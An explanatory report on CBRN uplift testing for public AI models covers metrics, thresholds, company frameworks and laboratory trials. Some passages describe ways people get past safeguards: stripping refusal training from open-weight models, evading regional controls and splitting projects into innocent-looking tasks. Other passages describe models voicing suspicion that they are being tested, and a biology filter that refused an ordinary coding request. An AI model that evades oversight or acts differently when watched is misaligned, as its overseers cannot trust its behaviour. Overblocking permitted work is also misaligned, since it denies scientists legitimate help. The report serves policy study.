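# Minimum safety standards to keep public AI models from aiding weapons of mass destruction, and whether rival states could agree on them

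## What weapons uplift is and how a release test would measure it

General-purpose AI models answer questions on almost any subject, including the science behind weapons that can kill large numbers of people. Governments classify these weapons as chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN). A company that releases a model to the public may also be giving access to someone who wants to build such a weapon. What should the company have to prove before release? And could states that distrust each other, above all China, the United States and the United Kingdom, ask for the same proof?

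A release test is the set of evaluations a model must pass before the public may use or download it. It mainly measures uplift, which is how much more able a person is to complete a harmful task with an AI model than with the other tools already available. Researchers in rival countries already divide the problem in similar ways. For example, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, separates what a model can do, who might misuse it and under what conditions.

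*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) expresses uplift as a ratio, U = HAI / H, where H is how well people perform a task with ordinary resources such as web search, and HAI is how well they perform it with the model's help. A value of 1 means the model adds nothing, and a value of 5 means people perform five times as well with it. If nobody can do the task without the model, H is zero and the ratio becomes infinite, which the paper treats as a flag for the closest scrutiny. A regulator would also need the raw success rates, because a rise from 1 in 1,000 to 5 in 1,000 gives the same U as a rise from 15% to 75%.

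A test also needs a pass line, the result that separates a model that may be released from one that may not. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), of Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, propose one in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. They call uplift "material" only if the model improves a score by at least 10% of the scale and the gain is statistically significant, both when people write a plan from scratch and when they revise an existing one. Because the study checks many scores at once, it also applies a Bonferroni correction, which makes each gain harder to count as significant.

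Vaccaro and colleagues warn that this kind of correction can conceal real risks. They want trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter, and they want developers who claim safety to show that any effect falls within limits set in advance. Under the Amazon rule, a model passes unless the study finds uplift, which a small or noisy study is less likely to detect. Two governments could therefore agree on a definition of uplift and still reach opposite verdicts on the same model, because they assign the burden of proof differently.

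### Who, which weapon, and compared with what

The meaning of an uplift figure depends on three choices, one of which is whom the AI helps. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) sorts attackers into novices with basic science training, semi-skilled people, expert teams with laboratory access, and state programmes. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, lone actors gain mainly information and help with troubleshooting, while organised groups can pool their skills to act on the same information. States may gain proportionally less because they already have more capability, but even a modest improvement could matter more for them.

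In an agreement between rivals, a test aimed at non-state actors, meaning people or groups acting without a government, requires less of the parties than one that covers state programmes, because no state has to disclose what its own weapons scientists would gain. Anterola and colleagues say the leading companies' thresholds do not cover state programmes. Steph Guerra, who leads work on AI and biotechnology at the American research organisation RAND, says that model safeguards alone will not slow a sophisticated state with a bioweapons programme.

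The weapon matters as much as the attacker when measuring uplift. Gupta and colleagues asked 527 non-experts to write attack plans, some with a pre-release model and others with only a search engine, and specialists scored the plans. Each scenario involved an attack intended to cause at least 100 casualties, except the nuclear one, which involved acquiring and smuggling material.

| Weapon type | Model-assisted plans with expert-level instruction | Material uplift |
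|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | No |
| Biological | 19% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | Yes |
| Nuclear (smuggling) | 26% | No |

In the chemical row, specialists often rated the model's instruction as expert-level, but plans written with its help did not improve enough over those written with a search engine to count as material uplift. A single "CBRN score" would have hidden both this mismatch and the radiological result.

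The last choice is what to compare the model with. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that most evaluations use web search, but also suggests specialist textbooks when the attacker is skilled. OpenAI's framework, as quoted by Anterola and colleagues, uses the tools available in 2021, before chatbots were in common use. Other developers compare a new model with those already public. The American company Reflection ran a trial, described in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), to see whether its Beam model helped novices more than Kimi K3, a Chinese model already in circulation. It concluded that neither offered material uplift. But the trial is weak evidence of safety, because the sample was small, one outlier skewed it, and the result was not statistically significant.

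A deeper problem with using existing models as the baseline is that the baseline moves. Each new model can add a little uplift, pass because the increase is small, and then become the baseline for the next. A permissive release in one country also makes the test easier to pass in the rival country. A baseline fixed at a date such as 2021 avoids this drift, but it penalizes a new model for giving help that anyone can already get elsewhere.

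### From intention to attack

An attacker has to get through several stages to cause mass casualties. For biology, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists these as forming the idea, designing the agent, acquiring materials, building the weapon, releasing it and possibly amplifying the effects. Anterola and colleagues match similar stages with the main obstacle at each. Planning mostly requires information. Acquisition is constrained by physical limits and supplier screening, production requires skills learned through hands-on practice, and release poses other practical problems. A chatbot helps most at stages where the main obstacle is a lack of information.

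If every stage must succeed, the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each stage. Olvera's *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* gives the example of seven stages with a 50% chance each, which together succeed less than 1% of the time. If a model made one of those stages certain, the overall chance would double but remain under 2%. If it instead raised all seven to 80%, the overall chance would be about 21%, some 27 times the original. A model that helps a lot at one stage may therefore matter less than one that helps moderately at every stage, and a test of only one stage cannot distinguish between them.

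Anterola and colleagues also caution that treating each stage as a single hurdle understates the risk, because some stages offer several routes and an attacker needs only one of them to work. They add that biological design software and laboratory automation are weakening obstacles that used to be physical. They conclude that the evidence on biology is still too limited to support a numerical pass mark.

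There are few historical cases to check this reasoning against. The best known is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese apocalyptic cult whose members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995. Japan's Ministry of Justice, in *Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks*, reports 13 dead and more than 5,800 injured, and says the cult's leader ordered the attack to prevent a police raid. Tokyo Weekender reports 14 dead and says purer sarin would have killed significantly more people.

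The cult had tried biological weapons first, but those attacks appear to have harmed no one. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* describes a group with about 10,000 members in Japan, millions of dollars for weapons and a biological programme led by a man who had done doctoral studies in virology. Bleek thinks the cult probably never obtained a potent agent, and that poor dispersal would have limited the damage if it had. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary who led a study of the cult, said in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) that chemical weapons were easier to make because a trained chemist can follow a recipe, while growing bacteria takes a hands-on feel.

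Bleek warns against generalising from such an unusual case, and much of Aum's failure was due to bungling. Still, Aum had money, people and intent but lacked practical know-how. A release test most needs to measure whether a model can supply that know-how, and the cheapest tests do not measure it.

### The ladder of tests

Knowledge questions are the most basic level of test. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) used a multiple-choice set with 1,273 items on biology and 408 on chemistry. Such tests run automatically and produce scores that anyone can compare, but they measure recall.

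Practical troubleshooting tasks come next. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the non-profit SecureBio and academic partners, has 322 questions about experiments that have gone wrong, chosen because a web search does not answer them. In April 2025, TIME's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears* reported that virologists with doctorates averaged 22.1% in their own specialities and OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8%. A year later, the latest models scored between 55% and 61%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Novices working with AI models scored 28%. The two results may come from different models, but the gap suggests that users miss much of what a model can do. A laboratory trial with 153 novices also found no significant gain from AI.

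Another method is expert red-teaming, in which specialists play the attacker and try to get dangerous help from a model. According to the Stanford microbiologist David Relman, whose account appears in SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026), a chatbot volunteered steps he had not thought to ask about. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that such answers reflect public information and do not enable real-world harm. Red-teaming cannot settle this disagreement because, as Vaccaro and colleagues point out, it usually stops once the model produces harmful text and rarely checks what the same person could have done with a search engine.

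A controlled trial measures uplift as the difference in results between a group that works with the model and one that works without it. These trials are slow and expensive. Gupta and colleagues invited more than 7,000 people to get 527 participants, and specialists who did not know which plans had involved the model scored each plan four to six times. Nobody carried out the plans, however. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) stresses the wide gap between describing a biological threat and producing one, especially for people without expertise.

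Trials in real laboratories narrow that gap, but they have to use harmless stand-ins. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers who studied actual weapons work could breach national security law or the treaties banning biological and chemical weapons. "You can't test biology end to end," Guerra said in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence*. Cost is another barrier to any shared standard, because few states could match the funding of Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, the lab has £100 million of government money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic.

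Cheap tests can clear a model that scores poorly. A 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment explains that a model that fails a task much easier than advising on a weapon is unlikely to manage the harder one. A good score shows little except that a costlier test is needed. The leading models now beat specialists on many of these questions, so the cheap tests no longer clear them, and the decision depends on the tests that are hardest to run and repeat.

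Every test on the ladder also depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out a model's full ability. A model may score badly because it lacks the knowledge, because it refuses to answer, or because the tester asked clumsily. The Carnegie primer recommends using experienced researchers with enough time and resources to get the best performance they can, and adding a safety margin in case someone later does better. This has reportedly happened in cybersecurity, where, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, outside groups added supporting software to some models and found greater abilities than the tests before release had shown. Tests also overstate a model's ability when it has memorised the answers from its training data. Two governments would therefore have to agree on how much effort testers put into elicitation, as well as on the questions.

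### Why biology dominates, and why nuclear tests need secrets

Most published tests concern biology. Biological weapons worry developers, and SFist reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cites their destructive potential and the difficulty of defending against them. Biology is also relatively easy to test, because growing a harmless microbe takes many of the same skills as growing a dangerous one. Chemical risks have received less attention, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

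Nuclear weapons present a different difficulty because the people who know whether an answer is dangerous are often not allowed to say so. Anthropic concedes that a private company cannot easily assess these risks alone. It turned to the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency responsible for the nuclear stockpile, whose staff spent a year red-teaming Claude in a secure environment. The agency then gave Anthropic a list of warning signs at a classification level it could share. They used the list to build a filter that caught 94.8% of weapons-related queries in a preliminary test on artificial examples, with no false alarms. On real traffic, the filter wrongly flagged some conversations about events in the Middle East.

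That arrangement works between a government and a company in its own country. The United States and China could hardly give each other the marking scheme for testing models on nuclear weapons, because the scheme would reveal weapons knowledge. Each side could grade models using its own secrets and share only the verdicts, but each would have to trust the other's grading.

### Two ways to pass

A model can pass a release test because it lacks the dangerous ability, or because it has the ability and its safeguards stop users from accessing it. Safeguards include training the model to refuse, filtering inputs and outputs, and checking accounts. Ability and safeguards need different tests. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers often measure ability before adding safeguards, then test separately whether dangerous information still gets through. A capability threshold, such as those Anthropic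 sets for Claude, makes extra safeguards compulsory above a stated level of ability.

The radiological result in the Amazon study shows how a model can move from one kind of pass to the other. After finding material uplift, the developers trained the model against the requests concerned and updated the filter around it. When they retested the model, it no longer crossed the threshold. This can be a reasonable basis for releasing a hosted model, which runs only on servers its developer or a contractor controls, because the developer can watch for misuse, close accounts and repair a safeguard that fails.

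Safeguards are still a weaker guarantee than a model's inability to help. Sophisticated attackers get past them about half the time when given ten attempts, according to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). If the attempts were independent, such a safeguard would stop about 93% of individual attempts. A passing score for safeguards therefore means little unless it specifies how many attempts the attacker gets.

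The safeguard argument largely fails for open-weight models. Anyone can download the model's parameters, run them privately and modify them, and the developer can't monitor or recall the copies. The download doesn't include the filters that run on the company's servers. The model keeps its refusal training, but Guerra's team at RAND found that removing it was "pretty trivial and low-cost" in the models they tested, which were comparable in ability to frontier models. Researchers are working on safeguards that resist tampering, though Guerra doubts they will ever fully succeed.

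The only dependable reason to pass an open-weight model, then, is that it is unable to help someone build a weapon of mass destruction. Testers have to check this on the version an attacker would use, with the refusals removed and extra training added. Few developers test to that standard. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. One family met all four of the evaluation practices the paper proposes, and most met none.

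## Anthropic's biological and chemical weapons thresholds for Claude

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, has had a written policy for releasing them since 2023. The policy consists of if-then commitments. If a model reaches a stated level of ability, the company must have stated safeguards in place before releasing it. States that distrust each other could agree to such a rule even while disagreeing about how dangerous today's models are. But they would have to agree on how to tell when a model has reached the threshold, and Anthropic's releases between May 2025 and November 2026 show how hard this is to judge even within one company.

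Anthropic describes its baseline safeguards, ASL-2 (AI Safety Level 2), as training a model to refuse dangerous CBRN requests and protecting its parameters from opportunistic thieves. The next level, ASL-3, has to withstand sophisticated non-state attackers, whether they want weapons help from the model or want to steal it. ASL-3 applies to any model that has reached the threshold or that Anthropic cannot yet say is "sufficiently far below" it.

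That last clause reverses the burden of proof in the Amazon rule, because a model gets the extra safeguards if the company is unsure.

### Claude Opus 4: safeguards because of doubt

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, the relevant threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons was CBRN-3. Anthropic wrote that a model would reach this threshold if it could "significantly assist individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds" in getting, making or using such weapons. The definition sets no numerical cutoff, so the company had to design tests and decide what result would count as significant.

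Anthropic describes the tests in the *System card* for Opus 4, published alongside the model. They included expert red-teaming, long virology tasks, knowledge questions, and a check on whether the model could help someone evade DNA suppliers' screening of orders. In another test, participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and another could also use Opus 4 with its safeguards removed. The plans scored 25% on average without the model and 63% with it, an uplift ratio of 2.53.

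Anthropic had estimated beforehand that a ratio of 5 or more would add significant risk, and that 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable. Opus 4 was only just within the acceptable range. The trial graded only written plans, not laboratory work.

Opus 4 was also clearly better than an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, at some harmless tasks that stand in for weapons work. Anthropic could not show that Opus 4 had reached the threshold, but it could no longer rule that out, so it activated ASL-3. Anthropic later called this "a precautionary decision".

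Caution was fairly easy for Anthropic because it had already started preparing the new protections and could release the model with them in place. If doubt about whether the model had reached the threshold had blocked its release, the company would have had a much stronger incentive to conclude that it hadn't. An international rule that blocked models whenever there was such doubt would give every party the same incentive.

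### One threshold for known weapons, another for novel ones

In November 2025, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.5 had not reached the next threshold, CBRN-4, which concerned help to state weapons programmes with moderate resources. But it acknowledged that this threshold, too, was becoming harder to rule out.

Anthropic adopted version 3.0 of the policy in February 2026. The new version puts less weight on deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold and more on assessing overall risk, according to *Section 2*, a page of notes on the system card for the Mythos Preview model. Anthropic now publishes regular Risk Reports covering all its models, as well as a system card for each new one. It uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, neither of which covers radiological or nuclear weapons.

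CB-1 concerns known weapons. According to *CB Threat Models*, a model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a chemical or biological weapon and use it with potentially catastrophic results. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 describes CB-2, which concerns novel weapons, as "functionally replacing rare expert talent". The company regards the need for such talent as the main obstacle to developing these weapons.

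Anthropic changed the wording of CB-2 in the spring. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in companies' terms, compares the two versions in *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. The older version focused on models helping expert-backed teams with moderate resources. Under the newer one, a model reaches the threshold only if it can stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic reported the change in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 and called it a clarification.

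It looks like more than that. Comparing teams with and without a model can show whether it helps them. It is much harder to test whether a model could replace the world's best specialists, and a model could help a great deal without coming close to that. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", yet judged it to be below CB-2, which would have been harder to defend under the older description.

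Anthropic's judgements on CB-2 since then, in order of release, have been consistent in their result and less so in their confidence.

| Model | Has it reached CB-2? | How Anthropic qualified or explained the judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | No | "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" |
| Opus 5 | No | Treated as having CB-1 capabilities only |
| Mythos 5.1 | No | Held "with some uncertainty" |
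| Opus 5.5 | No | Weaknesses "limit its ability to substitute for scarce human expertise" |
| Mythos 5.2 | No | Good at literature review and computation, poor at judging novelty |

The judgements on CB-1 are also uncertain. Anthropic said that it would "treat" Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, which is weaker than saying that it has them. According to *Behold Mythos!*, the company found it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level knowledge could use Mythos 5 for weapons. As with Opus 4, Anthropic applies the safeguards without having proved the danger.

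### What Anthropic reported for Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2

In its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, released in September, Anthropic based its CB-2 judgement mainly on a comparison with the previous model. Opus 5.5 "differed only modestly" from Mythos 5.1 across the tests, and had not improved on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered "disqualifying" in that model. This is reasonable for a single release, but as with any moving baseline, modest gains over many releases could add up to a large one that no single comparison would show.

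The results for Mythos 5.2, released in November, are more detailed. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews each major system card, quotes them at length in his commentary *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Participants used the model on two difficult research scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare-earth metals. Graders then scored their reports.

- Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5.
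- Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it.
- No report for this or any earlier model has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

The time saved nearly doubled in two months, while the plans remained mostly unworkable. Anthropic gave more weight to the plans' failings, which fits a threshold about replacing experts. The time saved would have mattered more under a threshold about helping experts. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's decision but points out that the company has not made clear what higher number would have changed it.

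Anthropic carries out the "then" half of the commitment by offering two versions of the model. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that both versions use the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. Organisations doing biomedical or security research can apply for Mythos, which has looser ones. When Fable's filters block a biology question, the older Opus 5 answers it instead, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

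These filters have been a nuisance to legitimate scientists. Patro (2026), in *Fable is not a useful model*, describes asking the original Fable to help rewrite a widely used program for analysing gene activity in a different programming language. The filter immediately rejected the request on safety grounds, although it was a software job. Anthropic has since relaxed the filters, cutting biology blocks by about 85% in August while still barring work in virology and toxicology, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). In early testing of Fable 5.2, blocks fell by roughly another 40%. If the two cuts compound, Fable now blocks about 9% of what it blocked at first.

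Anthropic says the safeguards on Fable 5.2 are as robust as those on Fable 5.1. That may well be true, but readers cannot confirm it from the number of blocked requests, which would fall whether the filter had become more accurate or more lenient. A shared standard would need to measure how many dangerous requests get through.

### How OpenAI and Google draw the line

OpenAI's framework of April 2025 has two levels for biological and chemical weapons. A model is "High" if it gives novices meaningful help to create a known threat, measured against the 2021 baseline. It is "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or if it can be connected to laboratory equipment and produce a known or novel biological threat from start to finish without human intervention. The framework requires safeguards before a High model is released and while a Critical model is still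 in development.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Its September 2025 framework has one level for CBRN misuse. A model reaches it by helping people with low to medium resources enough to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. The company also sets earlier alert points so it can prepare before a model reaches that level.

The three frameworks agree fairly well on a model that helps a novice make a known weapon. They come apart elsewhere:

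- **A model that helps experts but cannot replace them.** Anthropic would place it below CB-2. OpenAI could call it Critical if the help were enough for an expert to develop a novel threat. Google has no higher level to put it in.
- **A model that can run an automated laboratory to produce a known biological agent.** This would be Critical at OpenAI. At Anthropic it would meet only CB-1, because the weapon is not novel.
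- **A model that helps with a radiological weapon, as Amazon's did before retraining.** Only Google's level covers it.

These differences come from the wording alone, before anyone runs a test. All three companies are based in the same country or owned by a company there, and they write for similar audiences. If they set the upper threshold at such different levels, China and the United States are unlikely to set it at the same level by accident. The lower threshold is a more promising starting point for an agreement.

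### Misuse that Anthropic found after release

Anthropic sets thresholds and filters before it releases a model. In September 2026, it published a report on misuse it had disrupted after release, between December 2025 and August 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Five of the case studies concern biology. According to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*, these involve researchers who used Claude for advanced work that could also aid weapons development.

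McPhillips reported for CNN, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, that the users had got around controls that block Claude in certain regions and disguised the purpose of their research. Some of the work may have been gain-of-function research, which alters a pathogen and can make it spread more easily or do more harm. WDBO reported that in one case someone had asked Claude to help make a virus more harmful.

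Anthropic banned the accounts, strengthened its safeguards and, where it thought appropriate, shared what it had learned with the authorities and other companies. Published reports do not show that any of these people wanted a weapon. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* explains that the company acted because the research was sensitive and the users tried to hide it. A legitimate scientist might ask many of the same questions, and someone with bad intentions can split a project into dozens of innocent-looking tasks.

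This is a reason to monitor accounts as well as filter requests. A filter that checks one request at a time will miss a project split across several, but an investigator who can see the whole account may notice it. The safeguards in place at release were also limited, since these users reached the model despite the regional controls and worked with it until Anthropic stopped them. The report can include only the cases Anthropic detected.

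These users were researchers, while CB-1 is about people with only a basic technical background. In all but one of the misuse cases across the whole report, users worked with Claude Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models, not the more powerful Fable or Mythos class. A release test that covered only the most powerful models and only novices would have missed much of this activity. Anthropic could respond only because it hosts Claude.

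### A company that grades its own work

Anthropic writes the thresholds, designs most of the tests, interprets the results and decides whether to release the model. It can also change the policy. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post discussed on the Effective Altruism Forum around the release of Opus 4, objected that the company had altered an earlier commitment. One commenter wondered whether the "precautionary" label meant Anthropic had technically kept its word, since it had never declared that Opus 4 had reached ASL-3.

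The changes continued in August with Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which has sections on an updated threshold for novel weapons, what the company redacts, and how it reviews the reports. There may be good reasons for each change, because nobody writing a policy in 2023 could have anticipated the models of 2026. But the company was preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn, and it had a financial stake in where the thresholds were set. Greg Casar, a member of the US Congress, raised a political objection, telling Common Dreams that the country is "counting on AI corporations to voluntarily block weapons of mass destruction".

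Anthropic says that outsiders test its models and that anyone can read the results. The outside organisations Frontier Design and METR tested Opus 5.5 before release, according to *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). They also tested the model behind Mythos 5.2, as did the UK government's AI Security Institute.

Outside testing has had some effect, though the clearest example concerns AI research rather than weapons. Anthropic has another threshold for models that double the pace of its own AI research. METR estimated that AI was speeding up research inside the company by a factor of about 1.9, with a margin of error that extended above 2. Mowshowitz used the estimate to argue that Anthropic was wrong to say Mythos 5.2 had not reached the threshold. The day after the release, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold after all, based on what it expected from future models.

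That dispute was possible because the threshold was numerical and an outsider had measured it, whereas the CB-2 threshold has no number. The summary of the Opus 5.5 card cites outside findings to support Anthropic's judgement on AI research but none to support its judgement on biology. Critics can see from what Anthropic publishes that the biological judgement is uncertain, but they don't have enough information to show that it is wrong.

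Mowshowitz has another worry, which independent graders would not resolve. The results improve a little with each model, and each time Anthropic decides that the improvement is too small to matter. He expects that someone will eventually find a way around the weaknesses that now hold the models back, and that the results will then jump suddenly. He is "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance".

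In the Mythos 5.2 results, the teams reported significant operational problems, some of which Anthropic attributes to its products and tools and not necessarily to the model's ability. Better software could therefore raise the scores without a new model or system card. Compared with other recent Claude models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 also more often voiced suspicion that they were being tested. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

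Retesting on a schedule would help with the software problem. In 2025, Anthropic's rule called for a full assessment after a large increase in computing power or after six months of accumulated improvements. A common standard could adopt the second condition, since dates are one of the few things rival governments can check without trusting each other.

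## A laboratory trial of whether AI helps novices do biology

Most of the results Anthropic weighed when it released Claude came from graders reading what people had written, but an attacker would also have to do the laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of whether AI helps novices do that work. Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran it in the summer of 2025, giving 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory, about half of them with AI models and the rest without.

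The AI group did no better on the main measure. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, note that some readers took this as proof that biology depends on hands-on know-how, while others concluded only that the models of 2025 were not yet good enough. A release test for chatbots could be fairly lenient if a lack of know-how is what holds novices back, but if the models were the problem, the result will no longer apply once they improve enough.

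### How the trial worked

The participants came from the Boston area and were mostly undergraduates. About half studied a biological subject, but nobody with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques could join. Everyone took a four-hour course on using AI. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

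The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, with the companies' safety filters switched off. The internet group could use search engines, textbooks and YouTube, but firewalls blocked the chatbots. Neither group could ask another person for help.

Participants worked on five tasks: using a pipette accurately, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus and measuring RNA. Together these resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks involved a harmless virus that laboratories use to carry genes and a harmless strain of bacteria, and they were not connected to one another, so completing all five would not produce anything dangerous.

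Staff gave each participant a goal but no instructions. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a list of materials, some of them irrelevant, and had to work out what they needed. They could try each task as often as they liked over 39 four-hour sessions. The people who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

Hong and colleagues registered their main measure, completion of the three central tasks (cells, DNA and virus), before the trial began. This makes it harder to pick out a flattering result afterwards. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members sell the models, helped pay for the trial and had a representative on its advisory board, but the funders had no authority over the design.

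### What the novices managed to do

Four people in the AI group completed all three central tasks, compared with five in the internet group.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using a pipette | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Growing cells | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Producing a virus | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
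| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
| All three central tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |

The last column gives the uplift ratio U. The estimate for the central tasks was 0.79, which suggests that AI made people slightly worse at them. The interval is very wide, though, and the data are consistent with anything from AI cutting a novice's chances of success by three-quarters to multiplying them by 2.6.

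The clearest sign that AI helped was in growing cells. The AI group succeeded about six days sooner on average and needed fewer attempts. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% of the AI group and 63% of the internet group succeeded, a statistically significant difference. But that comparison leaves out the 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions, and Hong and colleagues did not correct for testing several tasks at once, so the result is suggestive at best.

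The researchers also tracked how far each person got. At 21 of the 22 steps they monitored, a larger share of the AI group than of the other group got that far. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical similar task by about 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. By that estimate, there is an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. This is reasonable evidence of a small benefit, but weak evidence about whether a novice with AI could complete the whole process.

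### Why no significant difference is not proof of no effect

A trial can fail to find an effect because there is none or because it had too few successes to detect one. This trial had nine successes across both groups. If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have been ahead, at 7.8%.

Hong and colleagues had expected many more participants to succeed. Their pilot work suggested that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would complete the central tasks, and about 75 people per group would have been enough to detect a gap of that size. Specialists and experienced forecasters also guessed too high, at 12% and 27%. The work was much harder than any of them had assumed, and when successes are rare, a trial needs more participants to detect a difference between groups.

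How large? Suppose a regulator wants to know whether AI doubles a novice's chance of success. The standard formula for the number of people needed in each group is:

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the success rate without AI, p₂ is the rate with it, and p̄ is the average of the two. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.842 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real effect.

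In this trial 6.6% of the internet group succeeded, so p₁ is 0.066. Doubling that gives a p₂ of 0.132, and the average of the two, p̄, is 0.099. The two terms in the square brackets are then 0.828 and 0.353. The square of their sum is about 1.395, and dividing by 0.066² gives about 321 people per group, or 642 in all. That is more than four times the number who took part. If the base rate were 6%, the trial would need 356 people per group.

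Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test, which looks only for improvement and needs fewer people, but even this test would have needed about 253 people per group. They calculated that the trial had roughly a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which at rates this low is nearly the same as doubling the success rate.

The trial does rule out the possibility that AI turned most novices into competent virologists, because an effect that large would have been clear even with 153 people. The results are also hard to reconcile with the gap the specialists forecast.

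### Evidence that points the other way

Results on the Virology Capabilities Test are the best-known reason to expect AI to help. Each question lists four to ten statements, and the test-taker must pick every correct one. This is partly why specialists averaged only about 22%, although they had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except AI or colleagues.

OpenAI's o3 scored about twice as high and beat 94% of the virologists on questions in their own specialities. By May 2026, newer models had matched teams of top virologists, according to the Hindustan Times.

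It is still a written test. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* describes it as a measure of virology knowledge that leaves out explicitly hazardous material and does not show whether someone could misuse biology from start to finish. Scores reported under the test's name can also be hard to compare, because they may cover different questions. Reflection counted 279 questions in the full set, rather than the 322 usually cited, and tested Beam only on the 107 that do not need images.

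In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave the questions to people. The study, from the company Scale AI and SecureBio, appeared in the same month as the laboratory trial and used several of the same models. Novices worked at a computer on eight sets of biology problems, for up to 13 hours on the longest. On the Virology Capabilities Test, they scored 5.1% with the internet alone and 27.7% with AI. With AI, they outscored the specialists on this test and on two of the three other sets where a comparison was possible.

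Zhang and colleagues describe novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate across all the tasks, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but this figure is a ratio of odds. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, so the uplift ratio a regulator would calculate is closer to 3.4. The effect is still large, and the interval for the odds ratio is well above 1.

The sample is a weakness. Ten people without a science background answered all the written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between working with and without AI, and another 47 with technical training did the coding tasks. A few participants found some of the questions posted online. The study also reports that 89.6% of participants gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards, which doesn't show that the safeguards never got in the way.

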